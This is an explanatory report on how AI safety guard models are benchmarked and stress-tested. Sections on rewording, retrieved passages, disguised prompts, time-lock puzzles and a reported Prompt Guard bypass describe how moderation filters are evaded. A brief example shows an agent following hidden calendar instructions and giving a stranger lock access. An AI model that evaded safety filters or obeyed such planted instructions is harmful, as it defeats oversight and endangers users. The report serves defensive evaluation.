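gpt-oss-safeguard is close to the leaders in two columns and far behind in the third. Part of the reason may be the policy it receives. As *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, OpenAI supplies no default policy, so every team of testers has to write or adapt one. With OpenAI's own prompt, the 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.799 on ToxicChat. With the rules from YuFeng-XGuard's training data, it scored 0.710. The weights were the same, so a deployer who saw only the lower score might reject the model because of someone else's policy.

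Artificial Analysis published the policies it wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, so readers can check for this problem. Its gpt-oss-safeguard policy allows "a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults". A guard that followed it would lose points on a dataset whose labels treat all sexual content as harmful. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories Google advertises for the model, so the model also had to judge content outside those categories.

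A tester's choice of prompt can also change a guard's behaviour. Harsh and colleagues used a simplified prompt that made GuardReasoner answer in one word, although its developers had trained it to reason first. Its 51% recall in that test is weak evidence of how well it works when used as intended.

The results for Qwen3Guard are even harder to explain. In the ICLR study, it caught only 55% of 154 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, while the next four guards in the ranking caught 99% or more. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 0.998 on StrongREJECT for the same size of Qwen3Guard, meaning it missed almost nothing. Either the teams used different versions of the requests or one of the set-ups had a fault.

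#### Model versions

Many summaries of benchmark results don't specify which version of Llama Guard they refer to, although the versions perform very differently. Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a drop-in replacement for Llama Guard 3, yet it scored lower than the older 8-billion-parameter version in several independent tests.

| Test | Measure | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, prompts | F1 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
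| TRACE, responses | F1 | 0.660 | 0.629 |
| Ten-benchmark average, prompts | F1 | 0.736 | 0.681 |
| Data-protection test | Recall | 0.327 | 0.060 |

The data-protection test comes from *Poly-Guard* (2025), which introduces a dataset based on written policies and laws, in this case the European Union's data-protection law. Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 0.644 on this test, twice that of its successor, and the abandoned toolkit LLM Guard had a recall of 0.745. Recall does not show how many harmless items each tool flagged, so LLM Guard may have flagged more of everything. But deployers who handle only text have good reason to test both Llama Guard 3 and 4 before upgrading, given the repeated decline between them.

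#### Training on similar examples

A guard also does better on a benchmark that resembles its training data. Islam and colleagues showed this by training the same kind of guard three times, each time on a different dataset, and measuring every version's F1 score on all three datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.704 |
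| WildGuardMix | 0.823 | 0.889 | 0.693 |
| ToxicChat | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.837 |

Each version did best on the test set that matched its training data. All versions used the same guard design, so the differences come from the data. The third version was by far the best on ToxicChat but the worst on WildGuardMix, so which guard looks best depends on the test set.

The same problem may affect larger comparisons. Alibaba used S-Eval's training data as a foundation for YuFeng-XGuard and adopted its taxonomy. S-Eval also supplied the harmful prompts in TRACE, where YuFeng-XGuard did very well. Octopus, another guard in TRACE, was trained on S-Eval too. Both guards had therefore learned S-Eval's definition of harm, though this does not prove that either saw the test items in training.

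In Alibaba's own comparison, which model ranks first depends on whether the S-Eval dataset is included. The larger YuFeng-XGuard has the highest average F1 across all seven response benchmarks, 0.857. Without S-Eval, its average falls to 0.849, behind the 0.859 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with "controversial" counted as safe. The lead is small in both cases.

### Wrong and disputed labels

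Some disagreements between a guard and a benchmark come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Liu and colleagues corrected labels in several test sets and rescored Llama Guard 3. Some of its scores rose and others fell, none by more than 2.4 points. Changes of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched guards, but they could not explain the difference between an F1 of 0.38 and one of 0.87.

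When Alibaba applied one set of rules to training data collected from several datasets, some labels changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. It filtered out inconsistent examples, which made up about 10% of the data. Many of the original labels may have been correct under the rules used to assign them.

Mo, Wen and colleagues relabelled test data on a larger scale in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). Their benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 items from nine datasets under 15 shared harm categories. Three AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled every item. If all three agreed on whether an item was harmful and which categories it fell under, the researchers accepted the label. The other 12,327 items (38%) went to trained human annotators.

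That 38% includes disputes about categories alone, so the models disagreed less often about whether an item was harmful. Categories are hard to assign partly because they overlap. In one GuardZoo example, an AI agent reads a calendar entry containing hidden instructions and gives a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. Its final label lists agent safety, cyberattack and unethical behaviour, and an annotator who chose only one of these would count as disagreeing. People did not relabel the items on which all three models agreed, so any mistake the models shared probably remains.

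GuardZoo also suggests that much of a guard's measured error comes from a mismatch between its rules and the benchmark's. Mo and colleagues tested eight guards as released and again after training them on GuardZoo's labels. The guards' F1 scores ranged from 0.252 to 0.802 before retraining and from 0.898 to 0.914 afterwards.

Retraining on the benchmark's labels improved the guards' scores on that benchmark, but the improvement did not carry over well to new sources. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation data, which the training set excluded, the retrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.369 and the retrained Llama Guard 3 had 0.661. Harmful items are rare in ToxicChat, which lowers every guard's F1, but that cannot explain the gap between two guards tested on the same items.

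### Errors by language

In Wu and colleagues' results, 17 of the 18 guards had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 0.691 in English and 0.574 in Chinese. The researchers conclude that guards are generally better at judging Chinese, but F1 also rises when a larger share of the items is harmful, and ShieldGemma's scores make that explanation plausible. Google generated its synthetic training data in English, yet on reasoning its larger version scored 0.695 in Chinese and 0.561 in English. A guard that flags nearly everything will have a higher F1 wherever harmful items are more common. Separate miss and false positive rates for each language would show which explanation is right.

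*YuFeng-XGuard* covers more languages. On prompts from two multilingual benchmarks, it reports an average F1 of 0.533 for Llama Guard 4, 0.506 for ShieldGemma and 0.857 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's score fell to 0.658 when the researchers counted prompts it labeled "controversial" as safe. A forum that chose this looser setting to reduce false alarms in English could therefore lose much of its protection in other languages.

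Before building their guard, Alibaba's researchers also noticed weaker safety performance in several language families, including Slavic, Uralic and Austronesian. They responded by translating training data into 25 languages, chosen to cover a wide range of families. An average across languages can still hide a serious weakness in one of them, so a deployer in Jakarta needs the miss rate and false positive rate for Indonesian.

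Both studies report results by language, so neither can show whether a guard treats dialects of English differently. This is a serious gap because Perspective tends to flag African-American English too often. A guard could score well on English overall while blocking harmless messages from speakers of one dialect far more often than those from everyone else.

### The code behind the benchmarks

Researchers need working code to repeat a benchmark on a new guard. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently tried each benchmark's code, with a four-hour limit. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and chatbots' false statements, so the results are only indirect evidence about tests of guard models.

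| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after the researchers changed the code | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No code to run | 7 |

Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks worked without changes. The usual problems were incompatible library versions and references to folders that existed only on the original author's computer. When the code did run, getting it to work took about two hours on average. Just five benchmarks had flawless installation guides, and the researchers found no clear improvement in code quality over the two years.

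Repairs to a broken benchmark can affect results. Two teams fixing the same benchmark may process the data differently and still report scores under the same name. Chu and colleagues raise this risk but do not measure how often it changes a ranking. Such differences could produce discrepancies like the unexplained StrongREJECT scores for Qwen3Guard.

Researchers have little incentive to improve the quality of their code. Benchmarks by prominent authors received more citations, as did those with code that ran, but code quality scores made no clear difference. Still, benchmark authors published code for 87% of their papers, compared with 44% for other safety researchers, and updated it more often. Benchmarks need maintainers just as guard models do, because without repairs, people gradually lose the ability to run the same test in the same way.

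### What a deployer can learn from a benchmark

Benchmarks are most useful for narrowing the choice of guards. A guard is a poor candidate if it misses most items in a category that matters to the deployer, when tested under rules close to the deployer's own. Results that recur across several independent tests deserve more weight than first place in one. Benchmarks can also show a decline between versions of a guard if the items, settings and policy stay the same.

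Hu (2026) built Safety-Flag, which tests dedicated guard models and general-purpose language models on identical items from seven benchmarks, and released every decision and confidence score. A deployer can use such data to remove categories that don't apply, try a different threshold and recalculate the error rates without running any of the models.

Public benchmarks cannot show how often a model will be wrong on a particular service. A gaming forum's rules, jokes, slang and mix of languages, for example, will differ from the benchmark's. The share of harmful content can differ too. Half of the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, which makes comparison easier but is unlike most services' traffic.

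The remedy is a local test, which can be small. Suppose a forum's moderators label 300 harmless messages under their own policy, and a guard wrongly flags 30 of them. The guard's true false positive rate on such messages is then probably between about 7% and 14%. This estimate is rough, but a test of this size is precise enough to rule out a guard that would flag nearly half of them. Estimating the miss rate takes more work, because the moderators first have to find enough harmful messages, including ones their existing filter missed.

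## Stress tests: how well the models hold up

A guard that does well on a service's ordinary messages may still fail when the input is unusual or when someone disguises a harmful request. Stress tests look for such failures. Some change the input in ways that should not affect the verdict, and guards often fail these tests even with no attacker involved.

### Rewording a response

In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The paper tests six open guards, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, on reworded chatbot responses. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model reword the responses, then kept the versions that the same model judged to mean the same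 as the originals.

Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently rated safe had a rewording rated unsafe. The first range is uncertain because figures such as exactly 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell into the unsafe group, and because the small model may have kept some rewordings that changed the meaning.

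Pinneri and Louizos then retrained the guards to give every version of a response a similar score, which required no new human labels. For the larger Granite Guardian, the average flip rate across confidence levels fell from 28% to 9%, and accuracy on the BeaverTails benchmark rose from 80.8% to 82.9%. Training towards the average score made guards more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed scores towards "safe", and a guard that labels every response safe is always consistent. The researchers instead chose a target near the main cluster of scores, leaning slightly towards "unsafe" when the scores were evenly spread.

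They report that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, but their results are mixed. In these styles, the flip rate among responses that the model had confidently rated safe rose after retraining, from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian and from 6% to 10% for the larger Llama Guard 3.

### Adding harmless documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the user's question before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless passages change a guard's verdict. The tests used Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models that the researchers instructed to act as guards.

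The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and added five Wikipedia passages to each. Every guard judged each question with and without the passages. Eight chatbots then produced 54,179 responses, and the guards judged each response twice, once with the original question and once with the question plus the passages.

| | Questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of verdicts that changed | 10.9% | 8.4% |
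| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64%, in a hand-checked sample of 150 |

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on questions. It changed 24% of its verdicts when the passages were added, and 90% of those changes were for the worse. This means that about 22% of the 6,795 harmful questions went from caught to missed, and about 2% went from missed to caught. On responses, however, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards.

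A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, and for Llama Guard 4 they did so more often than relevant passages. On 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but two thirds of those changes were corrections. Encyclopaedia text therefore seems to make guards more likely to answer "safe", which reduces false alarms but also causes them to miss real harm. Other collections, such as a company's internal documents, might have a different effect.

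Two simple remedies helped only a little. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced verdict changes in most cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on questions were for the worse. Longer reasoning lowered the larger gpt-oss model's rate of verdict changes by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on responses. About 20% of the time, the smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. Deployers can avoid much of the problem by sending the guard the user's question before adding the passages, though they still need to check the passages separately for hidden instructions.

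### Disguised prompts

TRACE includes harmful prompts disguised in ten ways. Wu and colleagues found that guards varied widely in how well they detected these prompts, and that even the best guards failed on one type of disguise. The table gives F1 scores for two 8-billion-parameter guards.

| Guard | Text judged | Whole benchmark | Hardest type of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | Reasoning | 0.843 | 0.389 |
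| YuFeng-XGuard | Response | 0.861 | 0.352 |
| PolyGuard | Reasoning | 0.826 | 0.153 |
| PolyGuard | Response | 0.842 | 0.299 |

Part of the drop may instead be due to the chatbots failing to understand many of these prompts and so producing few harmful responses, since F1 falls when harmful items are rare. But at YuFeng-XGuard's usual error rates, this could explain its whole drop on responses only if about 4% of those responses were harmful, compared with 45% across the benchmark.

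Alibaba's own tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* also show large differences between guards. The table gives F1 scores on three sets of hostile prompts and on chatbots' responses to one of those sets.

| Guard | StrongREJECT | BreakShell | S-Eval attacks | Responses to S-Eval attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 0.823 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 0.992 | 0.914 | 0.867 | 0.815 |
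| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, "controversial" as unsafe | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.859 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, "controversial" as safe | 0.990 | 0.682 | 0.685 | 0.621 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.953 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0.444 | 0.277 |

All these guards would look robust on StrongREJECT alone. Alibaba's guard scores highest throughout, but Alibaba also created BreakShell and trained the guard partly on S-Eval data. Its score of 0.823 on responses to S-Eval attacks is an average over different disguises, so it can hide a serious weakness to one of them.

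Guards may also do well on public attack prompts because their training data included similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

The two sets are not directly comparable, because 600 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were, but this difference cannot explain most of the fall. Even assuming Qwen3Guard cleared every harmless public prompt, it caught 83% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 36% of the new harmful prompts.

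Young suspects that the guards were trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may have been harder. Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, though a small loss does not mean high accuracy. The Llama Guard results raise doubts about the set-up, because its versions caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of the harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.985 on StrongREJECT in Alibaba's tests.

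Young also found that Granite Guardian 3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. A deployer's software should therefore treat any output other than a valid verdict as an error, and never show the guard's output to users.

### What a proof can guarantee

Testers may have missed an attack that works, no matter how many a guard withstands. Formal verification instead aims to prove that a classifier makes no mistakes within a defined region of inputs.

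For text, researchers can define the region by the number of changed words. For a message *w* that receives the verdict *f(w)* from the classifier, *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certified radius of *d* to mean that *f(w′) = f(w)* for every message *w′* that differs from *w* in at most *d* words. The guarantee holds whichever replacements an attacker chooses, but if the original verdict is wrong, it is wrong throughout the region.

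Such regions are small in practice. Suppose a message has 20 words, the vocabulary has 30,000 words and the radius is 2. The certificate then covers about 171 billion messages, out of about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible messages of that length. Someone who rephrases the whole message will usually change more than two words and leave the region.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a paper from May 2026, define regions by meaning instead. A classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a score. The researchers took the lists for 10,000 known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *lᵢ* and an upper limit *uᵢ* for each number. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight *wᵢ*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher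 score, so the lowest score in the box comes from this total:

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and quick, but it covers only the final layer.

The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. None passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones, which proves that each set of boxes contains points the classifier would let through. But the classifiers had missed some of the harmful texts used to draw the boxes, scoring them between 0.002 and 0.070. A box that contains a missed text can never pass, so running the classifiers on those texts had already revealed failures. The method also cannot turn a failing point back into a text, so some of these points may not correspond to anything a person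 could write.

For the Llama classifier, the boxes were also too small to contain most harmful texts. A single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts, and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%.

The researchers also calculated a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted a statistical distribution to the harmful texts and worked out how much of it each classifier would flag. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but also increased the number of harmless test texts it wrongly flagged from 6 to 59 out of 100.

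### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some AI models, no prompt filter can work if it is much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message. Anyone can make one quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time.

1. An attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent.
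2. The filter does not have enough computing time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.
3. The AI model has enough time, so it solves the puzzle and follows the request.
4. The filter can block such prompts only if it also blocks innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, that harmless prompts are varied, and that the filter must let nearly all of them through.

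The theorem proves only that such a model can exist, so it may not apply to every chatbot. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that flaws dismissed as theoretical have caused real damage. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show how likely the theorem's attack is against an ordinary chatbot.

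*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, points out that guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Its example is Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-5. The theorem is less relevant to a deployer who uses the same guard with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, because the guard is no weaker than the chatbot.

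Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on response filters that holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the limit applies to harm that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. It does not rule out a guard recognising plain bomb-making instructions, so checking responses remains useful even where a prompt filter fails.

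### Open weights, attackers and repairs

Open weights make a guard easier to improve. Pinneri and Louizos could retrain the six guards in their study without the developers' help because the weights were public. Outsiders can also test a guard at length and report what they find.

Attackers have the same access. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the model card for the first Prompt Guard, warns that they may use the open model to design inputs that mislead it. They can test unlimited variations on their own computers without alerting anyone. An input that gets past the guard will probably work on every service that uses the same version and threshold. The provider of a closed guard can watch for repeated attempts and update the model for all its users at once, although outsiders can still probe it through its public service. None of these studies compares how often attackers get past open and closed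 guards in practice, so they do not settle which is safer.

Prompt Guard also had a documented flaw that was later repaired. In July 2024, SC Media reported that Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, had found a simple way to get malicious prompts past the model 99.8% of the time. The researchers told Meta and posted the problem on GitHub, and according to Priyanshu, Meta acknowledged it and began working on a fix. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), an entry in its incident monitor, classed the flaw as a hazard because nobody had reported harm.

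VIPS's *Prompt Guard 2* dates Meta's release of Prompt Guard 2 to April 2025, about nine months after Priyanshu's report. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a change to how the model processes text that makes it more resistant to attack. This change is probably the fix, because it matches the kind of weakness Priyanshu found.

The new version did well in Meta's own tests, which *Cybersecurity for Agents* summarises. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset. On AgentDojo, a public test for AI agents, 3.3% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 13.7% against a classifier from Protect AI. These figures cover attacks in general, so a deployer worried about the 2024 flaw would need to test for it directly.

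Deployers get the fix only if they switch to the new version, as Meta advises. Users of LLM Guard's original classifiers are unlikely to get an official fix for any new weakness, because Protect AI no longer maintains them.

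## Measurements on live traffic

Attackers are one reason a guard may do worse in use than on a benchmark. A more ordinary reason is that nearly all messages on most services are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% are harmful. Its guard has a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 5%.

1. Of the 5,000 harmful messages, the guard catches 4,200 and misses 800.
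2. Of the 995,000 harmless messages, it wrongly flags 49,750.
3. It therefore raises 53,950 flags, of which 4,200 are right, so its precision is 7.8%.

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same guard would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.89. On this service its F1 is 0.14, although its false positive and false negative rates are the same as they would be on the benchmark.

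For a recall *r*, a false positive rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the formula is:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

In the example, harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so lowering *f* improves precision far more than raising *r*. Even a guard that caught every harmful message would have a precision of only 9.1% if it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones.

| False positive rate | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Precision, with recall at 84% |
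|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,750 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 9,950 | 29.7% |
| 0.5% | 4,975 | 45.8% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 80.8% |

Cutting false alarms while keeping recall at 84% usually takes a better model. If the deployer instead raised the threshold until the false positive rate fell to 1%, recall might fall to 60%. The guard would then miss 2,000 harmful messages instead of 800, and 77% of its flags would still be wrong.

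Live traffic can also be easier than a benchmark. More than half of the "harmless" texts in the ICLR study had Perspective scores just below the cut-off, whereas much of a forum's traffic is messages like "thanks, that worked". A guard that wrongly flagged 11% of the study's harmless texts might wrongly flag a far smaller share of the forum's. Deployers therefore have to check real flags to measure precision, because they can't predict it reliably by putting a benchmark's error rates and their own base rate into the formula.

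### Counting the misses

Moderators can check flags fairly easily by reviewing a random sample and counting how many are right. Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, 800 of the 946,050 messages the guard leaves unflagged are harmful, or about one in 1,200, so moderators would need to read around 12,000 messages to find ten misses. They can save time by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. However, harmful messages that the guard scored near zero would still be very hard to find.

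Some services never have people review unflagged material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company's experts review content only when a classifier flags possible abuse. This limits how much private material staff see, but their reviews cannot reveal what the classifiers missed.

The number of flags is a poor substitute for either error rate. The child-protection organisation Thorn (2026) reported that its Safer tool classified more than 3.8 million files in 2025 as suspected new child sexual abuse material. If the tool's precision were 70%, about 2.7 million of those flags would be correct, but if it were 35%, only about 1.3 million would be. Totals also rise when more services start scanning for such material. ROOST warns that better tools may increase reports to child-safety hotlines even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

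### OpenAI's classifier for child-abuse images

OpenAI restricts access to its image classifier, but the classifier is an unusually informative case because OpenAI tested it on users' uploads as well as on a fixed set of images. OpenAI (2026) published the model card on 16 November, and ROOST describes it as the first for any classifier of child sexual abuse material.

The classifier complements hash matching, an older method that compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It also separately flags images that may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children helped train and test the classifier and gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases.

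Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the results from users' uploads and from three companies that tried the classifier early. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) discuss the results by race in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

| Where the test took place | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
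| OpenAI's test images | Flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and 84.5–90.3% for other racial groups | Recall by group |
| Uploads by OpenAI's users | 48% fewer flags than the existing tool, with roughly as many abuse images found | Change in precision |
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Flags that led to enforcement |
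| SafetyKit | Detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | Recall for one type of image |

OpenAI also estimated that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This estimate follows from the other two figures. If a tool finds the same number of abuse images with 52% as many flags, its precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

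The comparison does not give either tool's precision. Suppose the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them contained abuse. The new classifier would flag 520, including the same 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. If 400 had contained abuse, precision would have risen from 40% to 77%. A service needs to know which case is closer to the truth to plan how many reviewers to hire. In both cases, reviewers would see 480 fewer harmless images but as many distressing ones as before.

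The comparison also does not give the classifier's recall on live uploads, because neither tool's count includes abuse images that both missed. The existing tool may have been Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was using in September 2025. If so, the new classifier found about as much abuse as an established product while wasting less of reviewers' time.

The partners' figures are even harder to compare. The gap between fal's 72% and invideo AI's one in four does not establish a threefold difference in the classifier's accuracy, because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a company may have reasons not to ban an account over an image that a reviewer confirms. The base rate could matter too. With a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be 46% if one image in 1,000 showed abuse and 8% if one in 10,000 did. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card warns that precision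 on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

Deployers have few ways to test for themselves a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A forum can collect harmful messages and test a text guard on them, but possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. OpenAI notes that companies in the United States cannot lawfully use even simulated CSAM to test their AI models. A service can check how often the classifier wrongly flags ordinary family photographs, but it depends on others with lawful access to CSAM to measure recall.

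Results may also change after launch. The classifier's name in OpenAI's moderation guide, "omni-moderation-csam-latest", suggests that OpenAI can upgrade it the same way it upgrades its general moderation model.

### Unequal detection

The figures by race imply that the classifier missed 38.7% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, about 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates for the other groups, which ranged from 9.7% to 15.5%. Different base rates cannot explain this gap, because the miss rate is calculated only from images that do show abuse.

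ROOST reports that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, so age could explain part of the gap if more of the images tagged as Black showed very young children. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Both possibilities are reasons to investigate, but the classifier still misses images of these children whatever the cause. A service can lower its threshold to catch more of them, but only OpenAI can retrain the model on better examples.

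Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that publishing the card advances child safety. They think it gives safety teams, for the first time, the information that the earlier Tech Policy Press article called for. They praise its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, and they expect OpenAI to find the cause of the racial gap and show improvement. Their assessment is not fully independent, because co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which helps OpenAI distribute the classifier. But they prominently report the classifier's most damaging result, and their main argument does not depend on how good the classifier is.

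Rodriguez and colleagues argue that much of the missing information has to come from other developers. Because those developers don't publish model cards, nobody can tell whether their classifiers treat Black children better or worse than OpenAI's does. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect similar biases elsewhere, since researchers have found them for years in text moderation and image filtering. They also expect different results from classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British government's Child Abuse Image Database. The field has no standard measures for comparing the tools, and developers who disclose weaknesses risk criticism or legal liability that competitors avoid by staying silent.

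ROOST says that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, and that the card calls for shared, independent tests of all such tools. ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into these tools' accuracy. An independent test could use the same images for every tool, which would remove the differences in base rate and threshold that make the partners' results hard to compare.

### Cascades

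A common way to handle large numbers of false alarms is a cascade, in which a fast model screens everything and a slower model or a person checks what it flags. Child-safety teams already work this way. Hash matching finds known images, a classifier looks for new ones, and trained reviewers confirm its flags before the service reports them.

In October 2026 ROOST and Musubi published a guide, *Choosing and Routing Open Safety Models*, that covers cascades for text as well. According to Ponak and colleagues, it recommends that deployers compare models on accuracy under their own policy, cost at their own volume, speed, and how easily they can change the rules. It then discusses when to pass an item from a small model to a larger one, where to set the thresholds, and when a single model is better.

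Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists the company's own small model, CoPE-B-S1, at $0.01 per million tokens after a free allowance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50. Suppose each check in the million-message example uses 500 tokens, including the policy, and a person takes 30 seconds to review a flag.

The small model has the error rates from the original example. The large model catches 90% of harmful messages. It wrongly flags 2% of all harmless messages, but 10% of the harmless messages that the small model has already flagged, because those are harder to classify than average. All of these error rates are invented.

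| Design | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged | Precision | Cost of models | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 4,200 | 49,750 | 8% | $5 | 450 |
| Large model only | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | $1,250 | 203 |
| Cascade | 3,780 | 4,975 | 43% | $72 | 73 |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold | 4,275 | 14,925 | 22% | $198 | 160 |

The ordinary cascade costs $67 more than the small model alone and saves 377 hours of review. It has fewer false alarms than the large model alone, because both models have to flag a message before a person sees it. But it also catches the fewest harmful messages. The large model never sees the 800 that the small model missed, and it wrongly clears another 420. (If the two models tend to miss the same messages, the second loss will be smaller.)

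In the last row, the deployer recovers some of those messages by lowering the small model's threshold so that it forwards 95% of harmful messages and 15% of harmless ones. The cascade then catches more harmful messages than the small model alone, with less than a third of the false alarms. The first model in a cascade therefore needs a lower threshold than it would have if its flags went straight to moderators.

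The savings depend heavily on which larger model the deployer chooses. Zentropi lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, at $0.03 per million tokens. Running it on every message would cost $15, or more if it generated long reasoning. At that price, saving money is a weak reason to build a cascade, though a live chat might still need the small model's speed.

Another approach is to send difficult messages to a larger model, whether or not the small one flagged them. *SafeRoute*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, observes that small guards handle many inputs reliably and need a larger model's help with only a small fraction, and proposes choosing between the two models for each input. The larger model can then catch harm that the small one would have let through, but only if the system recognises which messages are difficult.

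#### Cascades in use

*Not everything needs an LLM* (Yoon, 2026) describes a working cascade at the software company PostHog that removes personal information from written summaries of how people use websites. Its purpose is privacy rather than abuse detection. A small model scores each summary on whether it names a real person and whether it shows contact details or an ID. If either score is 0.4 or higher, Google's Gemini rewrites the summary and the small model checks it again.

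In production at PostHog, 98.7% of summaries never go to Gemini. That figure measures how much work the small model saves, not its accuracy, because a summary containing a name that the model missed would still count towards the 98.7%. PostHog also found that asking two narrow questions instead of a single question produced about a tenth as many false flags. The same improvement in the million-message example would cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% and raise precision from 8% to 46%, with almost no extra resources, if recall did not fall.

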